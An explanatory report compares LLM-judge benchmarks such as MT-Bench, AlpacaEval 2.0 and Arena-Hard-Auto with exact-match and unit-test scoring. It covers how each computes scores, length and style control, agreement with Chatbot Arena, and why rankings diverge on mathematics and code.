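# Judge-based and exact-match scoring of language models: why the rankings differ on mathematics and code

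## Two ways to score a language model's answers

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and a rule for scoring a model's replies. Under most rules, either a program checks each reply against a known correct answer, such as the number that solves a mathematics problem, or a second language model grades it, often by comparing it with another reply to the same prompt. Developers rank models by both kinds of score, and the rankings sometimes differ.

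*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) prints two models' answers to a small problem that shows the difference between the two methods: how many integers satisfy the inequality |x + 5| < 10? The inequality holds when x lies strictly between -15 and 5, so the integers run from -14 to 4, and there are 19 of them. Assistant A gave a single sentence containing the number 19. Assistant B split the inequality into two cases, solved both, found the right range, and began to list the integers, but miscounted them as 20.

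A program that compares final numbers gives A full credit and B none. Zheng and colleagues showed the same two answers to GPT-4 and instructed it to solve the problem independently before comparing them. GPT-4 reproduced Assistant B's working, including the miscount, and declared B the winner, so the two methods ranked the answers in opposite orders. When GPT-4 was given the question without the answers, it got 19. This is a hand-picked failure of the March 2023 version of GPT-4, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen or how a current model would do.

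### Answers that a program can check

The number 19 is the problem's ground truth, the known correct answer that a program can check a response against. For programming problems, the ground truth is a set of tests. In answer matching, also called exact match, a program extracts the model's final answer from its text and checks by rule whether it equals the known one. Tone, layout and length affect the score only if they stop the program from finding the answer.

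*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a standard collection of mathematics problems from high-school competitions such as the AMC and the AIME. It has 12,500 problems, 5,000 of them for testing, across seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. In one problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the task is to find how many different groups of two he can choose. The answer is 7, because there are six pairs of different colours and one pair of yellows.

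Every solution in MATH puts its final answer inside a LaTeX "box" command, so a program can find it even after a page of working. The working does not affect the score. Hendrycks and colleagues also fixed how the answers are written, with probabilities as simplified fractions and polynomials in decreasing order of degree, and their comparison treats common equivalents such as 0.5 and 1/2 as the same. Scores can still vary with the evaluation program. *Skywork-Math* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, reports differences of up to 5% in MATH accuracy between programs that extract formulas differently, because the answers can be complicated expressions.

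Code needs a different kind of check because two correct programs may have hardly a line in common. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) compared generated programs with a reference solution using BLEU, a measure of overlapping wording, and found that incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones. They therefore scored each program by running it on unit tests, which supply an input and compare the output with the expected one.

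The usual summary of such results is pass@1, the probability that a single attempt at a problem is correct, averaged over the problems. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts passes. Codex, the model that Chen and colleagues introduced, solved 28.8% of their 164 problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100.

CodeContests applies the same idea to harder problems. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) took the benchmark's test problems from Codeforces, a site that runs programming competitions. In one Codeforces problem, "Backspace", a person types a string from left to right but may press the backspace key in place of any letter. The program must decide whether this can produce a given second string. For example, "ababa" can produce "ba" but not "bb". The problem statement includes a few worked examples, but the tests that determine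 the score are hidden, and the program must finish within two seconds.

The CodeContests test set has 165 problems. Each has an average of 9.4 hidden tests from the site and 192.7 more that Li and colleagues generated. They altered existing inputs and kept those on which 30 correct solutions gave the same output. A submission that fails even one test gets no credit, however elegant or readable its code is. In their headline result, AlphaCode solved 34.2% of problems with up to ten submissions per problem, so this is not a pass@1 figure.

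### Prompts without an answer key

A competition problem in mathematics has one right answer. A programming problem has many correct solutions, but tests can check their behaviour. A request for a travel blog post about Hawaii, which is one of the prompts in MT-Bench, has no single right answer and no behaviour to test. MT-Bench is the first of three judge benchmarks that come up often in this field.

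Zheng and colleagues wrote the 80 two-turn questions in MT-Bench by hand, ten in each of eight categories. In one question, the model must write a post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Other categories, such as mathematics and coding, are less open-ended. One sample question asks for the value of 4x³ - 9x - 14 at x = 2. The answer is zero, which a program could check.

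AlpacaEval uses 805 instructions that Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, combined from five public collections. They wanted the set to resemble what people had typed into an online demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. They could not release the demo's logs for privacy reasons. One instruction is to discuss the causes of the Great Depression, and another is to rewrite Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech as a hit rap song.

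Arena-Hard-Auto draws on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, began with 200,000 prompts from the site and had a model rate them for seven qualities, including specificity, complexity and the need for technical accuracy. They kept 500 highly rated prompts across 250 topics. Most are technical problems, but the set also includes a request for a folk tune in ABC notation (a way of writing music in plain letters), which no rule can mark right or wrong.

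An LLM judge scores the answers to prompts like these. It is a language model prompted to grade another model's answer or to choose the better of two. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) traces the method to a gap in the older automatic metrics, which require a task whose target can be formalised. A judge instead follows written instructions, which it can apply to any text. For the folk tune, the judge first composed a melody, then found GPT-4's tune slightly better than GPT-3.5's, mainly because GPT-4's had the two-part structure common in folk music. That preference is defensible, but another listener could reasonably have preferred GPT-3.5's tune.

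In single-answer grading, the judge reads one response and gives it a score, from 1 to 10 in MT-Bench. In pairwise comparison, it reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. The general pairwise instructions written by Zheng and colleagues tell the judge to consider factors such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, without giving accuracy a fixed weight.

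A pairwise verdict is also relative, so one of two wrong answers can still win. In another of their examples, the correct total for some books is $280. One assistant answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 preferred the second answer and called it correct, having made the same addition mistake itself. Answer matching would have given both assistants zero.

If every model is compared with every other, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of models. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto instead compare each model's answers with those of a fixed model, called the baseline. For the 72 models in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* data set, comparing every pair would take 2,556 comparisons per prompt, while a single baseline would require 72.

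The result is a win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the evaluated model's answer to the baseline model's, where a rule sets the weight of ties or degrees of preference. A model compared with itself should get 50% (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). Unlike an accuracy of 50%, this doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are right, because the baseline may be right on nearly every prompt or on very few.

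A reference answer is a solution shown to the judge as a guide to what is correct. The baseline model's answer is the one the judge compares with the evaluated model's answer, and it may be wrong. The two are easy to confuse because Dubois and colleagues call their baseline the "reference model".

### The original case for judge benchmarks

By 2023 developers were training language models on conversations to make assistants, which people clearly preferred to the base models. Zheng and colleagues argued that the established tests could not effectively distinguish the two, because they measured core abilities through short, closed questions. They demonstrated this with LLaMA-13B, a base model from Meta, and Vicuna-13B, their own conversational version of it.

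LLaMA and Vicuna both answered a multiple-choice question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, and both chose the answer that the money supply increases. A follow-up asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA repeated variations on the same phrase, while Vicuna wrote three organised paragraphs on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred Vicuna's answer and called it accurate. Most users would surely prefer it too, but its first paragraph claimed that bond purchases raise the cost of mortgages and car loans, when they normally lower it. GPT-4 did not point out this error.

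The published scores support the argument more systematically. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge across 57 subjects, and the MT-Bench column shows the average mark GPT-4 gave as judge.

| Model | MMLU (% correct) | MT-Bench (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 2.61 |
| Vicuna-7B, trained on 3,000 selected conversations | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-13B, trained on the full set | 52.1 | 6.39 |

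After tuning on only 3,000 conversations, the smaller model gained about two points on MMLU, while its MT-Bench score more than doubled. It overtook LLaMA-13B by a wide margin on MT-Bench but remained almost ten points behind it on MMLU. The fully trained Vicuna-13B gained five points on MMLU, so the claim that fixed-answer tests cannot separate tuned models from base models is perhaps a little strong. But that gain is small compared with the difference in usability between the tuned and base models.

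Zheng and colleagues described what the model learned from those 3,000 conversations as a style preferred by GPT-4 and, approximately, by people. A base model that rambles or repeats itself is a poor assistant whatever it knows, so a benchmark ought to register the improvement. But the judge's score can evidently rise a lot without a comparable rise in knowledge.

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" reports evidence that people often shared GPT-4's preferences as a judge. The study collected about 3,000 votes on MT-Bench answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. On first-turn answers, excluding ties and verdicts that changed with the order of presentation, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With those cases included, the figures fall to 66% and 63%. GPT-4 therefore predicted one person's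 preference about as well as another person did, but this does not show that it could tell which answer was correct.

Cost was another argument for judge-based scoring. Human evaluation is slow and expensive, and writing good closed questions can be expensive too. Li and colleagues report that the 500 multiple-choice questions of GPQA, a science benchmark, cost over $120,000 to produce, while evaluating a model on Arena-Hard-Auto costs $20.

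Zheng and colleagues recommended using judge-based benchmarks alongside the older tests. They argued that each kind measures a different aspect of a model and that no single benchmark is enough to determine its quality.

### Comparing the two rankings

A developer who follows that advice gets two ordered lists of models. The Spearman correlation is the usual measure of how closely two such lists agree. It is 1 when the orders are identical, near 0 when they are unrelated, and -1 when one is the reverse of the other. For five models, swapping two neighbours in one list lowers it from 1 to 0.9. The measure ignores the size of the gaps between models' scores, so swapping two neighbours with nearly equal scores lowers the correlation as much as swapping two whose scores are far apart.

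Developers commonly promote judge benchmarks by citing a high Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena, which records people's preferences. Dubois and colleagues report 0.98 for the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval. They call Chatbot Arena a "silver standard" and note that its voters may pay more attention to surface features than to qualities that are hard to check, such as factual accuracy. A benchmark could therefore predict the votes almost perfectly and still rank models differently from MATH or CodeContests.

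The question is when and why the two methods rank the same two models differently. Published leaderboards alone cannot answer it, because AlpacaEval and MATH differ in both their prompts and their scorers. A model may do better on AlpacaEval because it is better at essays than at algebra, or because the judge rewards answers like Assistant B's 20. To separate these explanations, one has to score the same answers to the same problems by both methods. This is possible only where a ground truth exists, so mathematics and code are the obvious places to look.

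## How MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto compute their scores

All three benchmarks use an LLM judge's verdicts on a fixed set of prompts, but they convert those verdicts into scores differently. MT-Bench averages marks out of ten, AlpacaEval 2.0 averages probabilities, and Arena-Hard-Auto fits a statistical model to verdicts on a five-level scale. These choices affect which models rank highest, even with the same judge.

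### MT-Bench

In MT-Bench, the evaluated model answers 80 questions and a follow-up to each. In the version that Zheng and colleagues used for their published scores, GPT-4 marks each answer from 1 to 10. It is instructed to explain its assessment briefly and then print the mark in a fixed format so that a program can find it. The model's score is the plain average of the 160 marks. In 2023, GPT-4 gave its own answers an average of 8.99 and GPT-3.5's answers 7.94.

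The eight categories are writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and the humanities. Each contributes 20 marks, so mathematics and coding together account for a quarter of the score. A model that is weak at both can compensate in the other six.

For mathematics questions, the judge's prompt also includes a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues obtained it by having the judge solve the problem in a separate run, without any model's answer in the prompt. The reference answer is therefore not independent of the judge.

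The follow-up questions made the judge's prompt harder to design. At first, each turn had its own prompt. In one conversation, the user asked for five ideas for turning famous artworks into activities for children, and then for a concrete plan for "your second example". Assistant A's second example was a Dalí painting and Assistant B's was the Mona Lisa. GPT-4 mixed up the two lists and rated B higher, on the grounds that A had not written a plan for the Mona Lisa. Such errors became much rarer when a single prompt contained both complete conversations.

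MT-Bench also has a pairwise version, in which the judge compares two models' answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. A model wins only if the judge prefers its answer both times, and conflicting verdicts count as a tie. The model's overall result is its average win rate against all the other models in the study, so it depends on which models are included. On the mathematics questions, GPT-4 had an average win rate of 66.1% and GPT-3.5 had 63.8%. The rates were close because both models failed some of the hard questions, but GPT-4 was clearly better when the judge compared the two directly.

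Marking answers one at a time takes fewer judgments than comparing every pair of models, but single marks may miss small differences between two answers. Zheng and colleagues also expected absolute marks to shift more than pairwise preferences if the judge model changed, so an MT-Bench score is hard to interpret without knowing which model was the judge.

The evidence for the value of these scores is their agreement with human judgments. On first-turn answers, GPT-4 agreed with human voters in 85% of 859 comparisons, excluding ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. With those cases included, it agreed in 66% of 1,343 comparisons. The 85% figure therefore leaves out more than a third of the comparisons. Chance agreement is also higher without ties, at 50% rather than 33%.

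GPT-4 agreed with people more often than they agreed with one another, partly because of how agreement is counted. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of voters agrees, but a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three voters. Zheng and colleagues therefore calculated a ceiling for the judge, which is how often the majority vote on a question matches an individual vote. Without ties, the ceiling was 90%, and GPT-4 came within five points of it. With ties included, the ceiling was 81%, and GPT-4 fell 15 points short.

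Excluding ties, agreement also rose with the difference in strength between the two models being judged, from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The six models in the study ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, so many of the comparisons were easy. Agreement is likely to be closer to 70% when a developer is choosing between two similar models.

The voters received almost the same instructions as GPT-4, and for some mathematics and reasoning questions they could look at a reference solution. But the study did not measure how often the answer they preferred was correct.

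### AlpacaEval 2.0

AlpacaEval 2.0 compares every model with a single baseline, the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo. The evaluated model responds to the benchmark's 805 instructions. A program then pairs each response with the baseline's stored response to the same instruction, puts the two in random order, and passes them to the judge, which is also GPT-4 Turbo.

The judge outputs a single token naming the response it prefers, without writing out any reasoning first. AlpacaEval uses the probabilities the judge assigns to each possible next token to calculate how strongly the judge prefers the evaluated model's response. The win rate is the average of these preferences, multiplied by 100. For example, if the judge's probabilities of preferring a model on three instructions are 0.9, 0.55 and 0.2, the win rate is 55%, although the judge prefers the model on two of the three.

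AlpacaEval 2.0 shows the judge each pair of answers in only one order, chosen at random, whereas the pairwise version of MT-Bench uses both orders. A judge's tendency to favour the first answer should roughly cancel out over 805 instructions, but it can still decide an individual verdict. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, the program derives the random order from the instruction, so the order for a given instruction is the same in every run.

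The first version of the benchmark, from 2023, used an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, as its baseline and recorded each preference as a simple win or loss. In January 2024 the developers switched to the stronger baseline to make the benchmark harder, and GPT-4's win rate fell from 95.3% to 23.6%. A win rate is therefore meaningful only in relation to a particular baseline and judge.

AlpacaEval's developers checked the first version's judge against crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Four workers compared the two outputs for each of about 650 instructions. GPT-4 matched the workers' majority preference 69.2% of the time, while a single worker matched the majority of the other three 65.7% of the time. A rule that always picked the longer output scored 62.2%, only 3.5 points below the single worker. The maintainers acknowledge that the workers often favoured style over factual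 accuracy, and they advise against using the benchmark to decide whether to release a model.

### The length-control regression

Once AlpacaEval had a public leaderboard, developers could raise their models' scores by making them write more. Dubois and colleagues therefore tried to estimate what the win rate would be if the evaluated model's outputs were the same length as the baseline's. They did not ask any model to rewrite its outputs. Instead, they fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, to the preferences that the judge had already expressed. For an evaluated model m, a baseline b and an instruction x, the predicted probability that the judge prefers m is:

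logistic[ θ(m) − θ(b) + φ(m,b) · tanh(d/s) + (ψ(m) − ψ(b)) · γ(x) ]

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), turns any number t into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, and larger numbers give higher probabilities. Here t is the sum of a model term, a length term and an instruction term.

The model term, θ(m) − θ(b), measures how much the judge generally prefers model m to model b, after accounting for length and the instruction.

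In the length term, d is the length of m's output minus the length of the baseline's output, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The tanh function is steep near zero and flattens towards 1 and −1, so extra length has less and less effect. The coefficient φ(m,b) measures how much length influences the judge when it compares these two models. It is positive if the judge tends to prefer m's output when that output is longer.

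The instruction term accounts for models doing better on some prompts than on others. For instance, the baseline might be much stronger at coding than at anything else. In this term, γ(x) is the instruction's difficulty for the baseline, and ψ(m) and ψ(b) measure how strongly each model's results depend on it.

To obtain the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set d to zero. Since tanh(0) is zero, the length term disappears, leaving:

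100 × the average over all x of logistic[ θ(m) − θ(b) + (ψ(m) − ψ(b)) · γ(x) ]

Suppose a model and the baseline are equally good on every instruction and φ is 1. If the model's output is longer by one standard deviation, the length term is tanh(1), or about 0.76, and the regression predicts a 68% chance that the judge will prefer it. Without the length term, it predicts 50%.

The formula keeps two useful properties of the raw win rate. A model still gets 50% against itself, and swapping the model with the baseline turns a score of 30% into 70%.

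Dubois and colleagues estimated the instruction difficulties once, from all the models together, and then fitted the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a model to the leaderboard does not change other models' scores. They also added a mild penalty on large values of φ to stop developers from gaming the length correction. Without it, a developer could truncate the answers on which a model does badly, so that its losses coincide with short outputs. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and raise the model's score to compensate. With the penalty, the regression attributes poor results to the model first.

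The controlled win rate is a prediction about hypothetical answers. The regression also does not account for what an answer contains. An answer that is longer because it includes a necessary step has the same length term as one that is equally long because it repeats itself.

### What length control changes

To test the adjustment, Dubois and colleagues prompted several models to be either as concise or as detailed as possible. The table shows the resulting win rates.

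| Model | Raw, concise | Raw, verbose | Controlled, concise | Controlled, verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (also the baseline) | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 12.8 | 15.8 | 22.0 |

Adding one sentence to GPT-4 Turbo's prompt changed its raw win rate by 41 points. The baseline was the same model without the added sentence. Length control reduced the change to about ten points, and almost eliminated it for Mixtral. For GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, the change only fell from 14 and 15 points, respectively, to about 12, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it grew slightly.

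These models have higher controlled win rates, so the same movement is smaller in relative terms. Dubois and colleagues reported that the normalised standard deviation, a relative measure, fell from 25% to 10%. Some of the remaining movement may be justified, since a model trying to be brief can leave out something useful.

The adjustment also reordered the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose outputs were a little over half as long as the baseline's, climbed 20 places as its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. Claude 3 Opus's win rate rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. Proprietary models generally gained, while the largest drops in rank were among open-source models tuned on preference data. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open-source developers having exploited the judge's bias toward longer outputs.

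Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The p-value for the improvement was 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The increase is therefore weaker evidence for the adjustment than it appears, though the adjustment has a good rationale regardless.

### How Arena-Hard-Auto chooses its prompts

Li and colleagues wanted an automatic way to select prompts that would separate good models from one another. They first removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English text from their 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. An embedding model then turned each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a clustering algorithm grouped the prompts into about 4,000 topics.

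GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for the seven qualities and gave it one point for each one it found. In the paper's examples, "Yo, what up my brother" gets no points, a question about who was president of the US in 1975 gets four, a physics problem about an accelerating aeroplane gets six, and a request for a program that counts the faces in each frame of a video gets all seven.

Li and colleagues dropped prompts with fewer than six points and topics averaging below five. (A post by Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, gives the cut-off for topics as six.) More than 500 topics remained. They chose 250 of them at random and took two prompts from each. The whole process cost about $500.

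Selecting the prompts makes the ranking agree much more closely with Chatbot Arena's. Li and colleagues also ranked 20 models on two sets of 500 prompts drawn at random from Chatbot Arena. These rankings had Spearman correlations of 0.65 and 0.73 with Chatbot Arena's ranking, compared with 0.95 for the selected prompts. Random prompts include many greetings and simple questions, on which most models do about equally well.

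### From five-level verdicts to a win rate

The first version of Arena-Hard-Auto compares each model's answers with those of the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The default judge, GPT-4 Turbo, is instructed to write its own answer to the prompt before it assesses the two models' answers. It must then compare them with its own and correct any mistakes it finds. After that, it considers whether they are helpful, relevant and concise, whether they are creative where the task calls for it, and whether they leave out anything important.

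Accuracy is therefore more prominent than in MT-Bench's general instructions, but the judge measures it against its own answer, which may be wrong.

The judge chooses one of five verdicts: A is significantly better, A is slightly better, the two are about equal, B is slightly better, or B is significantly better. It then repeats the comparison with the answers in the opposite order. This gives 1,000 verdicts for each model, all of which are used to calculate the score.

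*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), a study that reran a later version of the benchmark, gives the scoring rule: a strong preference counts as three wins, a slight preference as one, and a tie as half a win. A few strong losses can therefore outweigh a larger number of slight wins. If a model gets six slight wins and four strong losses in ten verdicts, the rule credits it with six wins and the baseline with twelve, so its win rate is 33%.

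Li and colleagues turn the verdicts into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a method published in 1952 for ranking competitors from the results of paired contests. It gives each competitor i a strength β(i) and predicts that i beats j with this probability:

logistic[ β(i) − β(j) ]

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning, and an advantage of 1 gives the stronger model a 73% chance. Fitting finds the strengths that best explain the observed results. On Chatbot Arena, where different models face different opponents, the method accounts for how strong those opponents are. In Arena-Hard-Auto the opponent is always the baseline, so the fitted win rate is just the weighted share of wins, and a simple count would put the models in the same order. Bradley-Terry becomes useful when the calculation also has to account for style.

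Each score has a 95% confidence interval, calculated by bootstrapping. A program draws verdicts at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, until it has a new set of the same size, and then recalculates every score. It does this 100 times, and the spread of the results gives the interval. On the leaderboard in the paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a win rate of 79.3%, with an interval from 77.2% to 81.3%. GPT-4o has 79.2%, with an interval from 77.3% to 80.9%. GPT-4o's interval falls entirely within Claude's, so Claude's first place is no real reason to think it better.

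### Style control

Length is not the only feature of presentation that can sway a judge, so Li and colleagues followed Chatbot Arena in adjusting for formatting too. Their style control adds four features to the Bradley-Terry model: the length of the answer, and the density of headings, bold text and lists. The predicted probability becomes:

logistic[ β(i) − β(j) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ ]

Each z measures how far the two answers differ on one feature, and each γ measures how much that difference affects the verdict. The controlled ranking uses only the strengths β. All models share the four γ coefficients, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient for each model.

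The two benchmarks also measure length differently. Arena-Hard-Auto divides the difference between two answers' lengths by their sum and then rescales the result. Before rescaling, answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. AlpacaEval's formula starts from the absolute difference, which is 20 tokens in both cases.

Li and colleagues tested style control by instructing Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to write in different styles. Markdown is the simple notation chatbots use for headings, bold text and lists.

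| Instruction to the model | Score without style control | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|
| No style instruction | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Explain in as much detail as possible | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Use as much markdown as possible | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Never use markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Asking for more detail raised the score by nine points without style control but lowered it by about two points with style control. The results for Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo were similar, and every model's style-controlled score was highest when the prompt gave no style instruction. Li and colleagues conclude that developers can't raise a style-controlled score by manipulating length or markdown.

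However, heavy markdown lowered Llama's controlled score by almost seven points, but hardly changed its raw score. The formatting may have made the answers worse while the judge's bias toward it hid this in the raw score, or the regression may have overcorrected. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations because it did not independently measure the answers' quality.

### Comparing the benchmarks with Chatbot Arena

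A high Spearman correlation shows that two rankings are similar overall, but not whether a benchmark can distinguish between two particular models. Li and colleagues therefore proposed further measures, including separability, the percentage of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap.

Confidence agreement compares a benchmark with Chatbot Arena one pair of models at a time. A pair scores 1 if both rankings separate the models confidently and in the same order, −1 if both separate them confidently but in opposite orders, and 0 if either ranking does not separate them confidently. The result is the average over the pairs.

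The comparison covers 20 models that were near the top of Chatbot Arena in April 2024. AlpacaEval appears in its length-controlled form.

| Measure | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence agreement | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Spearman correlation | 93.2% | 91.9% | 89.9% |
| Kendall correlation | 80.0% | 77.9% | 64.2% |
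| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.069 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Cost per model | $20 | $10 | $10 |

The Kendall correlation is the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 80% therefore means the two rankings match on 90% of pairs. The Brier score measures the error in a benchmark's predicted probability that one model is better than another, and penalises confident mistakes most heavily.

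MT-Bench has almost the same Spearman correlation as the others, but it confidently separates fewer than a quarter of the model pairs. It puts models in roughly the right order but often can't distinguish those close in rank. Arena-Hard-Auto separates 87.4% of pairs, slightly more than Chatbot Arena's 85.8%.

The agreement figures do not quite fit the stated definition. If unseparated pairs score 0, a benchmark's confidence agreement cannot be higher than its separability, but it is higher for Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench. Li and colleagues probably averaged over a smaller set of pairs, such as those Chatbot Arena separates. This would not change the order of the three benchmarks, but it would make the 90.9% agreement less impressive than it looks.

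AlpacaEval's correlation is also lower here than the 0.98 that Dubois and colleagues reported, probably because they used 38 models rather than 20. A small group of strong models is harder to rank than a larger group that includes weak ones.

The abstract of the Arena-Hard paper reports a correlation of 98.6%, while the table above gives 93.2%. The higher figure comes from a separate comparison, in which Li and colleagues applied style control to both the judge's verdicts and Chatbot Arena's votes on hard English prompts. When they applied it only to the votes, the correlation was 94.9%.

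The choice of judge makes a larger difference. On the same prompts, the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.95 with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge and 0.93 with GPT-4 Turbo, but only 0.77 with Claude 3 Opus and 0.71 with Llama 3 70B. Combining the verdicts of GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini raised the correlation to 0.97. The published correlation may therefore not hold if the benchmark is rerun with another judge.

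All of these measures treat Chatbot Arena users' votes as the truth, so a judge is rewarded for agreeing with users even when they are wrong. Length control and style control reduce the influence of presentation but do not check answers. The published validation of all three benchmarks therefore does not show how well they identify correct mathematics or working code, even though many of their prompts ask for one or the other.

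### Arena-Hard v2.0 and the benchmarks' present state

The gap between preference and correctness matters more in version 2.0 of Arena-Hard because its hard split contains only coding prompts (253) and mathematics prompts (247). The baseline is o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. The judge still writes its own answer, gives one of the five verdicts, and repeats the comparison with the answers in the other order.

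The judges are also newer. Yorke notes that the official setup uses Gemini 2.5 and applies style control. Users of OpenAI's API can choose GPT-4.1 instead. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, Yorke reproduced GPT-4.1 mini's published score to within a point (48.0% compared with 48.6%).

Version 2.0 covers the same two subjects as MATH and CodeContests, but without an answer key. Most of its prompts have no answer that a program could verify, and Yorke checked the answers to only four of the 500. A score of 48% means that the judge rated GPT-4.1 mini's answers almost as good as o3-mini's, after weighting and style control. The score does not measure how many problems either model solved.

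In the main experiment, in October 2026, Yorke ran the GPT-4.1 judge 17 times over the full set of Arena-Hard v2.0 prompts. The runs gave similar overall scores but often different individual verdicts, which affects how far readers can trust small gaps between models.

AlpacaEval 2.0 is more visibly out of date. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary entry by a software vendor, its latest official leaderboard dates from 27 December 2024 and includes no frontier models from 2026. Its baseline is a model from 2023. Strong current models would probably beat it on most of the 805 instructions, which would leave little room at the top of the scale to tell them apart.

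EvalScope, a toolkit for running many benchmarks, includes older versions of AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto. Its AlpacaEval uses a GPT-4 Turbo judge but does not support the length-controlled win rate. According to EvalScope's documentation, its Arena-Hard-Auto is the first version and lacks style control. A developer who uses EvalScope will get raw win rates, which are not comparable with the controlled scores on the published leaderboards.

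## How answer matching and unit tests compute accuracy, and where they err

The program that marks answers as right or wrong can itself make mistakes. A false positive is a wrong answer scored as right, and a false negative is a right answer scored as wrong. If a model really solves a share p of the problems, its expected score is:

p × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

Moderate errors don't change the ranking if the false-positive and false-negative rates are the same for every model, but they can reverse it if the rates differ. Suppose model A solves 80% of the problems and model B solves 77%, but the checker rejects 10% of A's correct answers and only 5% of B's. With no false positives, A scores 72% and B scores about 73%.

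### From a page of working to a verdict

To score a response to a MATH problem, a program has to find the final answer, rewrite it in a standard form, and test whether it equals the reference answer.

The program finds the answer by looking for an agreed marker. MATH's solutions put the answer in a LaTeX box. The Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, required a closing sentence: "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The prompt showed models this format in five worked examples. A model that ended with "So it's 1/9" got no credit, even if 1/9 was right.

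The next step, normalisation, removes differences that have no mathematical meaning, such as spaces and the dollar signs around a formula. The simplest equality test then checks whether the two strings are identical, but many correct answers fail it.

| Known answer | Model's answer | What the checker must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | Compare values, not characters |
| {1, 3} | {3, 1} | Ignore the order of a set |
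| 14 + 7√2 | 7√2 + 14 | Apply the rules of algebra |
| 1 | k = 1 | Drop the name of the variable |
| 3 hours | 180 minutes | Convert the units |
| 1/9 | So it's 1/9 (no box) | Find an answer that has no marker |

Developers can write a rule for each case, but they have to decide which differences matter. {3, 1} and {1, 3} are the same set, but (3, 1) and (1, 3) are different points. A rule that deletes units will match "3 hours" with 3, but also with "3 minutes". 0.333333 is close enough to 1/3 for most purposes, but not if the problem asks for an exact value.

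### Math-Verify and the re-scored leaderboard

A symbolic checker converts both answers into mathematical objects before comparing them. Math-Verify, which Hugging Face released in early 2025, does this with SymPy, a Python library for algebra. It parses 14 + 7√2 as a sum of two terms, so their order doesn't matter. Math-Verify also compares sets and matrices, and can evaluate two expressions numerically when their forms differ.

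The leaderboard's old checker also used SymPy, but it often failed before comparing answers. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports, for example, that the checker extracted nothing from "100%" or from a union of two intervals, and that it reduced the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 to the number 0.

Well before this, in July 2024, a user named invalid-access pointed out in *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score* (2024) that Llama 3.1 70B, then one of the strongest open models, scored only 2.72 on the hardest MATH problems. Another user suspected a parsing error, but nobody in the thread confirmed it.

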